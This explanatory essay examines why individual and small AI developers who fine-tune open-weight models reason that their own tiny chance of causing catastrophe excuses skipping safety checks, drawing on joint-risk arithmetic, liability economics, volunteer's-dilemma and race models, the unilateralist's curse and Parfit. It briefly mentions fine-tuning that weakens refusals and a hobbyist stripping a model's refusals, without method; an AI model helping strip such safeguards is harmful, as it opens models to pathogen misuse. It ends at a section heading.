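# Why individually negligible chances of building dangerous AI lead developers to neglect safety

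## The reasoning and who uses it

Many of the AI models that anyone can download come from individuals and small teams. A small developer here means any person, team or company that builds, modifies or publishes AI models or components without the resources of leading laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Such a developer may accept that AI could one day cause a catastrophe but conclude that its own model almost certainly will not, and that prevention is therefore someone else's job. That conclusion may well be right for a single developer. But when thousands of developers reach it, they can together create a considerable danger that none of them guards against.

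Take an imaginary company of three people. They have downloaded a free language model, trained it further on several thousand laboratory protocols in Korean, and plan to post the result on Friday for biology students to use. One of them wants two more weeks to check whether the extra training has weakened the model's refusals of dangerous requests, such as requests for help with growing a pathogen. The other two think this is out of proportion. Their reasoning, written out, goes like this:

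1. Thousands of teams publish models like ours.
2. If a model of this kind ever contributes to a catastrophe, it is very unlikely to be ours.
3. The check will cost us two weeks, whatever happens.
4. A team need not pay for precautions against a disaster that it is very unlikely to cause.
5. So we need not do the check.

The first three premises are claims of fact. The fourth is a rule about what people ought to do, and most of the philosophical dispute concerns it. The second premise also has a problem, because it can look more plausible as more developers join, even though no one's model becomes safer. Suppose that each of N teams has the same small chance, p, of causing a catastrophe. If one happens, the chance that a given team caused it is about 1/N, which shrinks as more teams join. But each team's own chance of causing one remains p, and the joint risk (the probability that at least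 one team causes a catastrophe) rises with each new team.

### Three arguments that are easy to confuse

The reasoning above is the small-chance argument that our project is very unlikely to be the dangerous one, so we need not take precautions. The two colleagues might also make the replaceability argument that if they do not release such a model, someone else will, so their choice makes no difference. Or they might make the other's-job argument that safety is the duty of the laboratory that made the original model, or of the deployer, the user or the regulator. People can easily switch between these arguments in a single conversation, but each can be true while the other two are false.

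If the finished model is too weak to help anyone with a pathogen, the chance of catastrophe is tiny. But if the company's protocols also come from its own unpublished experiments, nobody else could have built the model or can check how the new data changed it.

Suppose a hobbyist removes the refusals from a powerful model the day after its release. Twenty others would have done it within the week, so the hobbyist is replaceable. But the chance of serious misuse may still be far from tiny, and the hobbyist can hardly say that removing the refusals was somebody else's responsibility.

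In the remaining case, a specialist might write a unique component for a laboratory that designs viruses. The laboratory keeps the component to itself, has agreed to do all the safety testing, and has the staff and equipment to do it. Safety testing really is someone else's job here, even though the danger is considerable and no other specialist could have written the component.

Whether each argument holds depends on a different kind of fact: how dangerous the model is, what others would have released and when, and who is able and obliged to act. Replaceability also justifies less than people tend to conclude from it. If a similar model will appear anyway, that is a reason to think withholding one's own achieves little, but not a reason to skip the test, since users might choose a tested version over a careless one.

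The argument that safety is someone else's job has a reasonable version. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on AI openness and safety called the Columbia Convening, reports growing recognition that safety is at least as much a property of a whole system as of the model inside it. A company that puts a model into a product can filter requests, watch for abuse and cut off users, none of which the model's maker can do from a distance. The argument is fair for products but weaker for a model that someone downloads and runs at home, where no company controls how it is used. Even for products, the model's maker still has part of the safety work to do.

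### What the three people are publishing

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that publishers cannot in practice recall released weights, because people can copy and share them indefinitely. Publishers also cannot control how others modify the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include the harm it could do after malicious further training. It also puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones. So besides judging the model on their own machine, the three colleagues need some idea of what a malicious stranger could turn it into and how much easier their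 work has made the stranger's task.

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, takes far less data and computing power than training from scratch, which is why three people can do it. *When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of discussions on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, found that developers often turn to fine-tuning when a general model performs poorly in their own field. One asked which version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to train on Korean text. Discussion of fine-tuning centered on smaller models, which need less powerful hardware, but people had technical problems even with these. Other developers post quantized versions, which store the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper machines.

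A downstream developer is anyone who builds on a model or component that others made, and the model they start from is their base model. They usually publish the result with a model card, a document that describes the model's uses, tests and limits. A small developer has a selfish reason to write a long model card. *Learning From the Best* (2026) compared popular and unpopular models on Hugging Face and found that documentation length separated the two groups better than any other feature, whether popularity was measured by downloads or likes. But length is a poor guide to safety, because a long card may consist of installation instructions.

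"Catastrophic" has shifted in meaning. In the online debates of 2008 to 2010 it generally meant the death of everyone. It now also covers events that kill great numbers of people or cripple services on which a society depends, whether because a person misuses a model or because a system acts outside human control. Wrong answers, insults and biased hiring decisions are harms, but the term does not cover them. The wider meaning matters for small developers because it is hard to see how a fine-tuned protocol assistant could end the human race, but easier to see how it might give some help to a person who wants to start an epidemic.

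### Small developers in 2026

The group includes students, hobbyists, university laboratories, start-ups and loose online collectives. Hugging Face had 13 million users and more than two million public models at the end of 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). Developers with no company or institution behind them accounted for 17% of downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025. Much of their work is compressing, adapting and redistributing larger organisations' models. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, citing Stanford's AI Index, notes that the number of AI-related projects on the code-sharing site GitHub grew from one million in 2020 to more than five million in late 2025.

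About half of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads in total, while the top 200 models, 0.01% of the total, account for nearly half of all downloads. This gives some support to the argument that any one developer has a negligible chance of causing harm, but a model with few downloads can still be dangerous, because one capable user is enough for the gravest kinds of misuse.

Many of these different models are built on a few base models. *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that the share of new fine-tunes and other adaptations that started from Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. According to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, more organisations released open models in 2025, but fine-tuning became more concentrated on the models of five of them. Constellation Research quotes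 an August 2026 count by Hugging Face of 151,448 models derived from Qwen, with some 180 to 210 new ones a day. Alibaba gave Fortune (2026) a figure above 300,000. The totals depend on what one counts as a derivative, but on either count many other developers are doing what the three-person company does.

Developers sometimes adapt models that are already adaptations. Longpre and colleagues, in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), found that 7% of downloads went to models that had been adapted at least twice. The last developer in such a chain may know little about what the earlier ones tested.

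Many small developers build on the same few base models. This partly supports the argument that safety is someone else's job, because a repair to a base model can benefit everyone who later builds on it. But it also means that small developers' risks are not independent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a fault in a widely used model can spread to every application that relies on it. If ten thousand teams each dismiss their own small chance of building something dangerous, they may all be dismissing the same flaw.

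*If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) describes open models as frequently research artifacts, often less safe than closed models, and says that open-source contributors imagine they are building shared infrastructure. Contributors who think this way may not see their work as a finished product, and could naturally leave safety to whoever turns it into one.

### Early statements, 2008 to 2011

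The small-chance argument predates the models people now apply it to. In January 2010, Stuart Armstrong posted *Advice for AI makers* on the internet forum LessWrong, asking readers how to help a friend who was about to start programming AI. Armstrong reported that the friend justified starting with almost the same argument, that "he won't be able to make much of a difference to the subject" and so would not generate much risk. The argument did not stop the friend from looking for precautions, as he had asked Armstrong how to design a safer AI.

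Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a nonprofit that warned of the dangers of advanced AI, half agreed with the friend. He replied that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, was so hard to build that the "hordes of would-be meddling dabblers" had not killed everyone yet. Another reader of *Advice for AI makers* objected that there are two kinds of "mostly harmless", and that expecting someone to fail is very different from trusting them to take care. The objection is stronger now because a dabbler in 2010 had to invent the dangerous capability, whereas a downstream developer in 2026 downloads whatever capability the base model already has.

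Yudkowsky had earlier offered another explanation, based on competition. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a blog post from September 2008, he wrote that AGI researchers could vividly imagine a rival getting there first or their own money running out, but that a fatal mistake of their own was not as real to them. When urged to work on safety, they answered that less careful projects would overtake them. Yudkowsky admitted that it is "unsafe to say what other people are thinking", and his best evidence was that he had once talked this way himself.

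The comments under Yudkowsky's post partly support him. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, wrote that a group which solved safety before building AGI would probably not be first. He added that because Yudkowsky's group was one small group among many, its work was unlikely to affect humanity's future. Legg thus treated a group's smallness as a reason to expect little benefit from its precautions, whereas the small-chance argument treats it as a reason to expect little danger from its AI. Carl Shulman, another commenter, thought that cutting some precautions to beat a more reckless rival could be right in principle, but that the argument fails when people apply it with a bias in their own favour.

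A version of the other's-job argument appears in a November 2010 thread, *What I would like the SIAI to publish*. One commenter suggested that AGI researchers, who saw every day how hard their problem was, expected a final effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Such a project would have plenty of money for safety, so safety did not seem pressing. If a few people in a basement made the breakthrough instead, much as the Wright brothers did with the aeroplane, there would be no such money. Others doubted the comparison because first prototypes usually achieve little and decades of improvement follow.

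Participants in the same thread argued briefly over when a chance is small enough to ignore. One held that a low enough probability is negligible compared with other risks. Another answered that a 0.1% chance of killing everyone is morally equal to the certain death of 6.5 million people. A third pointed out that the same multiplication could oblige a developer to switch the machine on if it had a 0.2% chance of saving everyone. The next reply, which is the most useful for a small developer, was that this obligation does not hold if extra work could improve the odds. For the three colleagues, that work is the two-week check.

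Some builders did not accept the premise of danger, or at least not SIAI's version of it. Ben Goertzel ran AGI projects and had also served as SIAI's director of research. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), he wrote that he had yet to see a clear logical argument that an advanced AGI without a provably safe design would almost certainly lead to disaster. He expected a formal analysis to justify neither that idea nor complacency. Other builders may never have considered the question. In an interview published by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who took an interest in SIAI's work, said that AI developers "aren't necessarily aware of these issues".

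These are a few remarks from people in a small, quarrelsome circle, and several are about what other people think. They show that people made the arguments, but not how many developers believed them or acted on them.

### Does the reasoning cause the neglect?

The causal claim is that small developers neglect safety because they think their own chance of causing a catastrophe is negligible. This is a stronger claim than that developers say such things. If it is right, a developer who came to think the chance was considerable would take more precautions, even with the same budget, competitors and knowledge. The early statements already suggest most of the other explanations, and the table shows what we would expect to see if each were the main cause.

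| Explanation | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Small-chance reasoning | Developers accept the danger and want large laboratories to take precautions, but exempt themselves. They take more care once they believe that their own chance is not small. |
| Disbelief in the danger | Developers think that nobody's model could cause a catastrophe, including the largest laboratories' models. |
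| Cost | Developers test more when free tools, computing time or outside testers become available, though their estimate of the risk stays the same. |
| Competition | Developers cut tests when a rival is about to release, and restore them when a rule binds the rival too. |
| Ignorance of methods | Developers want to test but cannot name a suitable test. They begin once someone shows them one. |
| Correct judgement | Independent testers find that the neglected models add almost nothing to what people can already do, and developers of riskier models do take precautions. |

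Some of these reasons for neglecting safety are hard to separate. Cost and small-chance reasoning work together, since a low estimate of the risk matters only because precautions take time and money. To separate their effects, a researcher has to vary one while holding the other constant. Developers may also be unaware of safety methods through no fault of their own. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that important methods are still unfinished, and that some major developers of open-weight models put legal or technical obstacles in the way of good-faith outside testing of their safeguards. A small team might find that no good test exists, or that it is blocked from running the one that does.

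A developer that skips the tests because it thinks its risk is tiny may be right, and then "neglect" is too harsh a word. But its confidence should depend on the facts about its model. If the three colleagues would reason in exactly the same way about a model ten times as capable, they have not assessed the risk of this one. The lack of a catastrophe so far does little to show that they were right, and *Beyond the Binary* warns against treating it as evidence of safety.

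Developers may also decide to release a model first and look for a justification afterwards. Suppose a team argues that misuse is unlikely. When a cautious colleague shows that it is more likely than they thought, they answer that another team would release the model anyway. When she shows that no other team has the data, they answer that safety is Alibaba's job. If the release date never changes, none of these three arguments was the reason for it.

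## Models of how small risks add up and why each developer spends too little on safety

Suppose that n developers each release one model, and that each model has the same chance p of ever causing a catastrophe. Suppose also that these chances are independent, so that learning what one model did would tell us nothing about the others. One model causes no catastrophe with probability 1 − p. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so all n models cause none with probability (1 − p)^n. The joint risk, that at least one does, is therefore

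1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 10,000 developers independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance (p) of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. With p at 1 in 100,000 it is about 9.5%, and with p at 1 in a million about 1%. These figures are only illustrations, because nobody has measured p for small developers. But they show that "very unlikely" is too vague a description of p to tell us whether the combined risk is small. Chances of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million feel much the same to a developer, but 10,000 developers would probably cause a catastrophe at the first and almost certainly would not at the second.

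Each developer still has very little influence on the joint risk. When p is 1 in 10,000, the joint risk would fall by less than 0.004 percentage points if one of the 10,000 developers gave up its project. If all of them halved their own risk, it would fall from 63% to 39%. Every developer can truthfully say that its own precautions would hardly change the joint risk, although their precautions together would change it a great deal.

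### Shared flaws and unequal risks

Independence is a strong assumption when so many small developers build on the same few base models. In an extreme case, a popular base model might have a 1% chance of containing a hidden flaw that gives each of the 10,000 models built on it a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Without the flaw, none of them could cause one. Each developer's own chance would still be 1 in 10,000, but the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 1% instead of 63%. The average number of catastrophes would still be one, because there would be a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of about a hundred.

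For a given p, a shared flaw makes it less likely that any catastrophe happens. It also changes who can prevent one. A single careful developer might avert one of the hundred catastrophes but could hardly avert all of them, whereas the maker of the base model could remove the whole danger by finding the flaw before release. After release, a repair helps only those who download it. When the flaw is shared, the replaceability argument and the other's-job argument become stronger, while the small-chance argument is as strong as before. This comparison holds p fixed, but a capable base model may well raise p for everyone who builds on it by giving them abilities they could not have produced themselves.

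The developers' risks may also be very unequal. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 each have a 0.9% chance of building dangerous AI, and the other 9,900 each have a chance of about 1 in 100,000. The average is still 1 in 10,000 and the joint risk about 63%. If the 100 riskiest developers made their models perfectly safe, the joint risk would fall to 9.5%. If the other 9,900 did so instead, it would fall only to just under 60%.

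In such a population, the typical developer is right to think that the average overstates its own risk, and a rule that treated everyone alike would misdirect 99% of the effort. But a developer has to know which group it belongs to. The three people with their laboratory protocols can't infer much about their own risk from the fact that most developers are nearly harmless, because a model that knows laboratory biology is not typical of the models on Hugging Face. Their two-week check is partly a way to find out which group they are in.

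### One developer's accounts

Suppose the three-person company could hire outside testers for $50,000, and their work would cut its chance of causing a catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. The catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm, but the company can lose at most the $1 million it owns.

| | Society as a whole | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the catastrophe happens | $1 trillion | $1 million |
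| Expected loss without the testing | $100 million | $100 |
| Expected loss with the testing | $50 million | $50 |
| Value of the testing | $50 million | $50 |
| Cost of the testing | $50,000 | $50,000 |

Each dollar of testing saves society an expected $1,000 and saves the company a tenth of a cent. A company that looks only at its own accounts will not do the testing. The result does not depend on the exact value of p, either. If the true chance were 1 in 10 million, a thousand times smaller, the testing would still just pay for itself from society's point of view. (Whether people ought to multiply tiny chances by enormous harms in this way is a disputed question in ethics.)

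Economists call the difference between the two columns an externality, a cost or benefit of someone's decision that falls on other people. The owners would suffer in the catastrophe too, which gives them a reason to be careful, but they would bear only a very small part of the total harm. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, and each of the three owners values their own life at $10 million, the testing is worth another $1,500 to them, which is still far too little.

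Liability law can correct an externality by making those who cause harm pay for it, but it works badly when they cannot pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would cost them $100,000 in damages exactly like one that would cost $30,000. He concluded that such parties take too little care when doing something dangerous, and that they are too ready to take up dangerous activities in the first place, as when a utility with assets of $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

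How bad the problem is depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a developer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell found that parties with few enough assets take no care under strict liability, and that the negligence rule works better because a careful party escapes liability altogether. In the example, a developer under strict liability would need about $1 billion in assets before it was in its own financial interest to pay for the testing. Under a negligence rule that counted the testing as due care, $500 million would be enough. A company with $1 million would be far below either threshold.

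The company is also unlikely to solve the problem by buying insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would go towards damages they could never have paid anyway, and for the company that share would be nearly 100%. To break even, an insurer would have to charge the company $100 million for full cover, a hundred times what the company owns.

Governments can require developers to hold a minimum of assets or to buy insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that such requirements can improve decisions but can also shut out parties who have few assets but whose activities are worthwhile. Among AI developers, these would include most students and hobbyists. He also found that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when the insurer can observe it and to weaken it otherwise. An insurer could easily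 check whether a company had paid for outside testing, but would find it much harder to check whether someone had read through the training data carefully.

All this assumes that the victims can find the developer. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish injurers who cannot pay from those who never come to court, and call the second case the disappearing defendant problem. Someone who posts a model under a false name may never come to court, and then liability would give them no financial reason to be careful, even if they were very rich.

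The externality argument gives stronger grounds for thinking that developers take too little care than for thinking that they release too many models. A small developer who gives away a useful model also creates benefits for other people. If the Korean protocol assistant saves students $10 million worth of time, the company may collect none of it, and might not release the model if it considered only its own finances. These benefits to others could outweigh the risks to others. But they don't justify skipping the testing, because a tested model would save the students just as much time.

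### Ignorance that costs the developer nothing

The same accounts explain why a developer might never learn its chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose the company could spend $5,000 to find out whether p is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a billion. The testing would save the company $50 in the first case and practically nothing in the second. The company would skip the testing either way, so the information is worthless to it. The information is valuable to society, because the testing would be worth $50 million in the first case and only $500 in the second.

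The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar argument about elections in *The Myth of the Rational Voter*. A single vote hardly ever decides an election, so a voter gains almost nothing by studying economic policy and is free to believe whatever is most agreeable. Caplan calls this rational irrationality. It can happen without anyone calculating anything, as long as people never suffer for being wrong. Developers who misjudge how much memory a model needs find out the same afternoon, when the program crashes. But they will almost certainly never find out if they have misjudged the chance of a catastrophe, so they may as well believe what their colleagues, investors and friends believe.

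If this is right, it is harder to tell whether small-chance reasoning causes the neglect. Developers might skip precautions because they think their risk is tiny, or they might think their risk is tiny because that is comfortable to believe while skipping precautions. Careless developers would report low estimates in either case.

However, the argument predicts only that people will be wrong about the risk, not whether they will understate or exaggerate it. Someone who cannot affect the risk loses nothing by exaggerating it either, and in some circles alarm wins social approval. The argument explains complacency only if the people around the developer reward it. It also assumes that accurate beliefs take effort to acquire and bring no benefit. That assumption fails when a customer or an employer asks about safety, or when a developer is simply curious. It also overlooks that people who train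 models for a living learn a good deal about what the models can do without trying to.

### When one volunteer is enough

Some safety work needs to be done only once. If one developer writes a free program that tests whether fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals, everyone can use it. But each developer would rather somebody else wrote it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modeled this situation in 1985 as a game called the volunteer's dilemma.

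*Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) describes a version of the volunteer's dilemma in which each of n players decides, without knowing what the others will do, whether to volunteer. If at least one does, everyone receives a benefit b. Each volunteer pays a cost c, smaller than b. If nobody volunteers, everyone gets nothing.

Let q be the probability that a player abstains. A volunteer gets b − c for certain. An abstainer gets b unless all n − 1 others abstain too, which is worth b × (1 − q^(n−1)) on average. In an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing their own choice alone. If all players use the same q, and q is neither 0 nor 1, this requires that volunteering and abstaining be worth the same:

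b − c = b × (1 − q^(n−1)), and so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

The chance that nobody volunteers is q^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

Suppose the program would take $5,000 of work to write and would save each developer $50,000, so c/b is 0.1. With two developers, each abstains with probability 10%, and there is a 1% chance that nobody writes the program. With ten developers, each abstains with probability 77%, and the chance that nobody writes it rises to 7.7%. Adding developers makes the program less likely to be written, even though more people could write it.

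However, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) note in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* that the predicted chance of having no volunteer keeps rising with the size of the group but never exceeds c/b, which is 10% here. Among 10,000 developers, each one almost always abstains, but on average about 2.3 of them write the program. The volunteer's dilemma therefore predicts only modest neglect of useful tools that are easy to build.

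In experiments, Kopányi-Peuker found that people volunteered more often than the equilibrium predicts in most conditions, and that every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, looked for people who want to be the one who helps, even when someone else would do it. They classed between 15% and 36% of their subjects as such "let-me-do-it" types, depending on the cost of helping and whether the others would learn who had helped. They think such people explain the success of Wikipedia and of the Linux operating system, to which more than 12,000 programmers have contributed unpaid code. Open-source AI draws on the same tradition, so it is probably fairly good at producing shared safety tools.

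The game depends on two assumptions that often fail for safety. One is that c is smaller than b, so a player would act if they knew that nobody else would. But the company's $50,000 testing is worth only $50 to it, so it would not pay for the testing even if it were the only developer. The other assumption is that one contribution protects everybody, but each developer has to run a testing program on its own model. Bergstrom and colleagues similarly say that their enthusiasts can overcome the problem "unless widespread participation is needed".

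### When everyone must take care

When everyone has to take part, a weakest-link model fits better. Suppose each family on an island maintains the sea wall in front of its own house. Whether the island floods depends on the lowest stretch, so a family that builds higher than its least careful neighbour wastes its money, while a family that builds lower than everyone else exposes its own house to flooding. Any height that all the families share is therefore an equilibrium, as long as a higher wall is worth its cost when everyone builds it.

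The economist Jack Hirshleifer analysed such cases in 1983. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) summarises his result that people contribute considerably more to a weakest-link good than to an ordinary public good. On the island, nobody can leave the work to a more generous neighbour, because one person's wall cannot make up for a gap in another's.

Ten thousand AI developers who have never met give less reason for hope. Even if each independently had a 99.99% chance of taking proper care, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did not. This is the joint-risk formula again, applied to carelessness instead of catastrophe. A developer who works this out may conclude that somebody is bound to be careless and that its own care is therefore pointless.

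That conclusion holds only if the danger depends on the least careful developer. It does when many teams can release the same dangerous thing, such as a version of one powerful model without its refusals, because a single release gives everyone access. If each model instead carries a separate danger, the company's testing is still worth doing, because it halves the company's own risk however careless the other 9,999 are.

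### Races between developers

None of these models includes competition, which AGI researchers had cited as a reason to hurry as early as 2008. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams never finish their AIs, so the chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

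A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model covers three cases: no team knows any capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; or all teams know everyone's. The formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2.

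| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity makes a disaster more likely, and more teams usually do too. A larger μ makes it less likely, because cutting safety then helps a team little compared with being good at the work. Surprisingly, knowledge of teams' capabilities also raises the risk. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions, whereas a team that knows nothing about anyone's capability is less sure that cutting them would change the result. Adding teams can reduce the danger, however, when each team knows only its own capability and μ is large, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

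Each team in this model knows what risk it is taking and accepts it to keep its rivals from winning. The teams are not using the small-chance argument, and in the worst cases in the table the winner has, on average, a two-in-three chance of causing a disaster. The result also depends on the prize going to a single winner. That is a reasonable simplification for laboratories that expect the first superhuman AI to decide everything, but it does not describe most people who post fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, where a developer who comes second loses some downloads.

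In Polborn's model, every player, not just a single winner, ends up with a working technology and chooses how loosely to restrict it. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but if even one player goes beyond an unknown limit, a catastrophe strikes all of them. Otherwise, the players compete for a prize, and α measures how strongly the contest favours the most powerful technology. Each player's payoff is −1 in a catastrophe, 0 for losing the contest and π for winning it, where π can differ between players.

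A player who is stricter than the loosest rival can relax a little without adding risk, because the loosest player alone determines the risk. In equilibrium, all players therefore choose the same level of safety, even if some care far more about safety than others. The player who most wants to win limits how safe that level can be. If α is large enough, they all abandon restraint completely, even when the prize is worth very little to them compared with the catastrophe.

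In Polborn's model, two competitors are more dangerous than one, but adding more makes the outcome safer, as long as no one values winning more than avoiding a catastrophe. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman usually found that more competitors increased the danger. In Polborn's numerical example, the player who most wants to win values victory a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium then falls from 6.7% with two players to 2.6% with ten if α is 3, and from 42% to 21% if α is 30.

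The models give different results because they differ on when a team suffers for its own carelessness. In the 2013 race model, a careless team causes a disaster only if it wins. With more teams, it is less likely to win, so it has less to fear from cutting its precautions. In Polborn's model, a player who goes beyond the limit destroys everyone, whoever would have won the prize. The player therefore loses as much from a catastrophe with a hundred rivals as with one, but a small advantage is less likely to win the contest against a hundred.

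Polborn's result is not a reliable reason for optimism about small developers, even though the chance of catastrophe in his model falls to about 0.003% with 10,000 players and α at 3. He assumes a single limit shared by all players, so ten thousand reckless players are no more dangerous than one, whereas separate dangers would add up. His players lose only competitive strength by being careful, while the company has to spend $50,000. The 0.003% figure is also for the safest equilibrium. Complete recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium too, because once one player is completely reckless, the others gain nothing from restraint.

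### The most optimistic developer decides

The models so far assume that each developer pursues its own interests. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that someone may take a harmful step even if everyone cares only about the common good. Suppose several people could each take some step, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and only one of them needs to act for it to happen. Each estimates the step's value, with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive. A harmful step will then happen if even one person is optimistic enough to estimate that its value is positive.

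The joint-risk formula also gives the chance that at least one of N people acts, 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is now the chance that one person mistakes a harmful step for a good one. In the paper's example, the step's true value is −1. Nobody is biased or selfish, but the errors in people's estimates of that value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person then makes the mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that somebody acts is about 50% with four people and about 97% with twenty.

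The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, explains that the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everybody else thought the item was worth less. Bostrom and colleagues give the historical example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm and might provide a touch of home", but they went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

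The unilateralist's curse applies to small developers when many of them could release much the same thing. If twenty teams could publish a model that gives real help with making pathogens, and nineteen decide against it, the twentieth still determines whether such a model is released. A team that goes ahead when the others don't probably has the lowest estimate of the danger, since teams with low estimates are more likely to publish. The curse is weaker when the teams' errors are not independent. If all twenty rely on the same faulty test, they will mostly be right or wrong together, and in the extreme case a mistaken release is no more likely with twenty teams than with one.

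One remedy for the curse is for each person to ask, before acting, how good the step would look if everyone else had judged it harmful. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how cautious this should make people when the true values of possible steps also follow a bell curve, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. With two people, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. But a developer seldom knows how many others have considered the same release, because teams that decide against publishing rarely announce it.

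The authors also suggest pooling information, holding a vote, or deferring to existing laws and institutions. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed the dangers together. They did so at the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the research. But these scientists belonged to one profession and could meet in one place, whereas the developers who adapt open-weight models are scattered and often anonymous, and new ones keep joining them.

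The main objection to this deference is that lone dissenters have done a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. They concede that it is "not at all clear" that more conformity would have improved history, but answer that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past may have been so deferential that a push towards acting alone did them good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, emphasizes the concession.

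Neither side can settle the matter by counting famous cases, and open weights differ from most of those cases because a team cannot take the model back once it is published. A team that waits can still publish next month if its colleagues elsewhere have no objection. Waiting does the most harm when the model is urgently useful. For the three colleagues and their biology students, it would mean a two-week delay.

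## Whether it can be right to ignore a tiny chance of catastrophe

The case for testing the Korean protocol assistant depended on multiplying a tiny chance of catastrophe by an enormous harm. A developer can accept the figures and still deny that anyone has to multiply them. The small-chance argument depends on a denial like this, because its fourth premise is that a team need not pay for precautions against a disaster it is very unlikely to cause.

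Philosophers have mostly argued about this premise in connection with voting. Derek Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, a letter to the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, replied to two essays which claimed that an act utilitarian, who tries to maximise expected benefit, should ignore very tiny chances. Such a person would then have no reason to vote. Parfit took an estimate that a single vote has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election, which would affect 200 million Americans. If the better candidate's victory is worth b to the average American, and voting costs c, the expected value of a vote is

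b × 200 million × (1 / 100 million) − c = 2b − c

Voting is worthwhile if b is more than half of c. The chance that one vote decides the election is tiny, but the number of people affected roughly offsets this.

Parfit then allowed that people may be irrational if they worry about a one-in-a-million chance of accidentally killing one person. But most of us do not think that a nuclear engineer would be irrational to consider the same chance of accidentally killing a million people. The expected number of deaths is a millionth in the first case and one in the second. Parfit put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the engineer may ignore the risk. He later counted the neglect of small chances among the mistakes in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (1984), a chapter of his book *Reasons and Persons*.

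Tiny chances can also add up when they are repeated. An engineer who accepts a one-in-a-million chance of disaster on each of 10,000 working days has accepted a chance of about 1% over a career. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, similarly uses repetition to explain expected value. A 0.002% chance of a million deaths is equivalent to 20 deaths because, if someone took the gamble over and over, 20 people would die per gamble on average. Chappell concludes that ignoring such a chance is morally akin to ignoring 20 certain deaths.

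This appeal to the long run has a limit. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, imagines that Satan offers humanity a coin toss every fifty years. Heads brings bliss on an unimaginable number of planets, and tails brings everyone on Earth fifty years of agony. But the coin is so biased that, even if humanity accepts all 20 million offers, the chance of getting heads at least once is one in a googolplex, a number with more digits than the visible universe has atoms. If the prize is large enough, accepting each offer has the higher expected value, yet people who always accept will almost certainly get nothing but agony. Expected value is a good guide only when people take the gamble often enough for the rare result to occur. It probably will occur if 10,000 developers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe.

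### The case for ignoring some small risks
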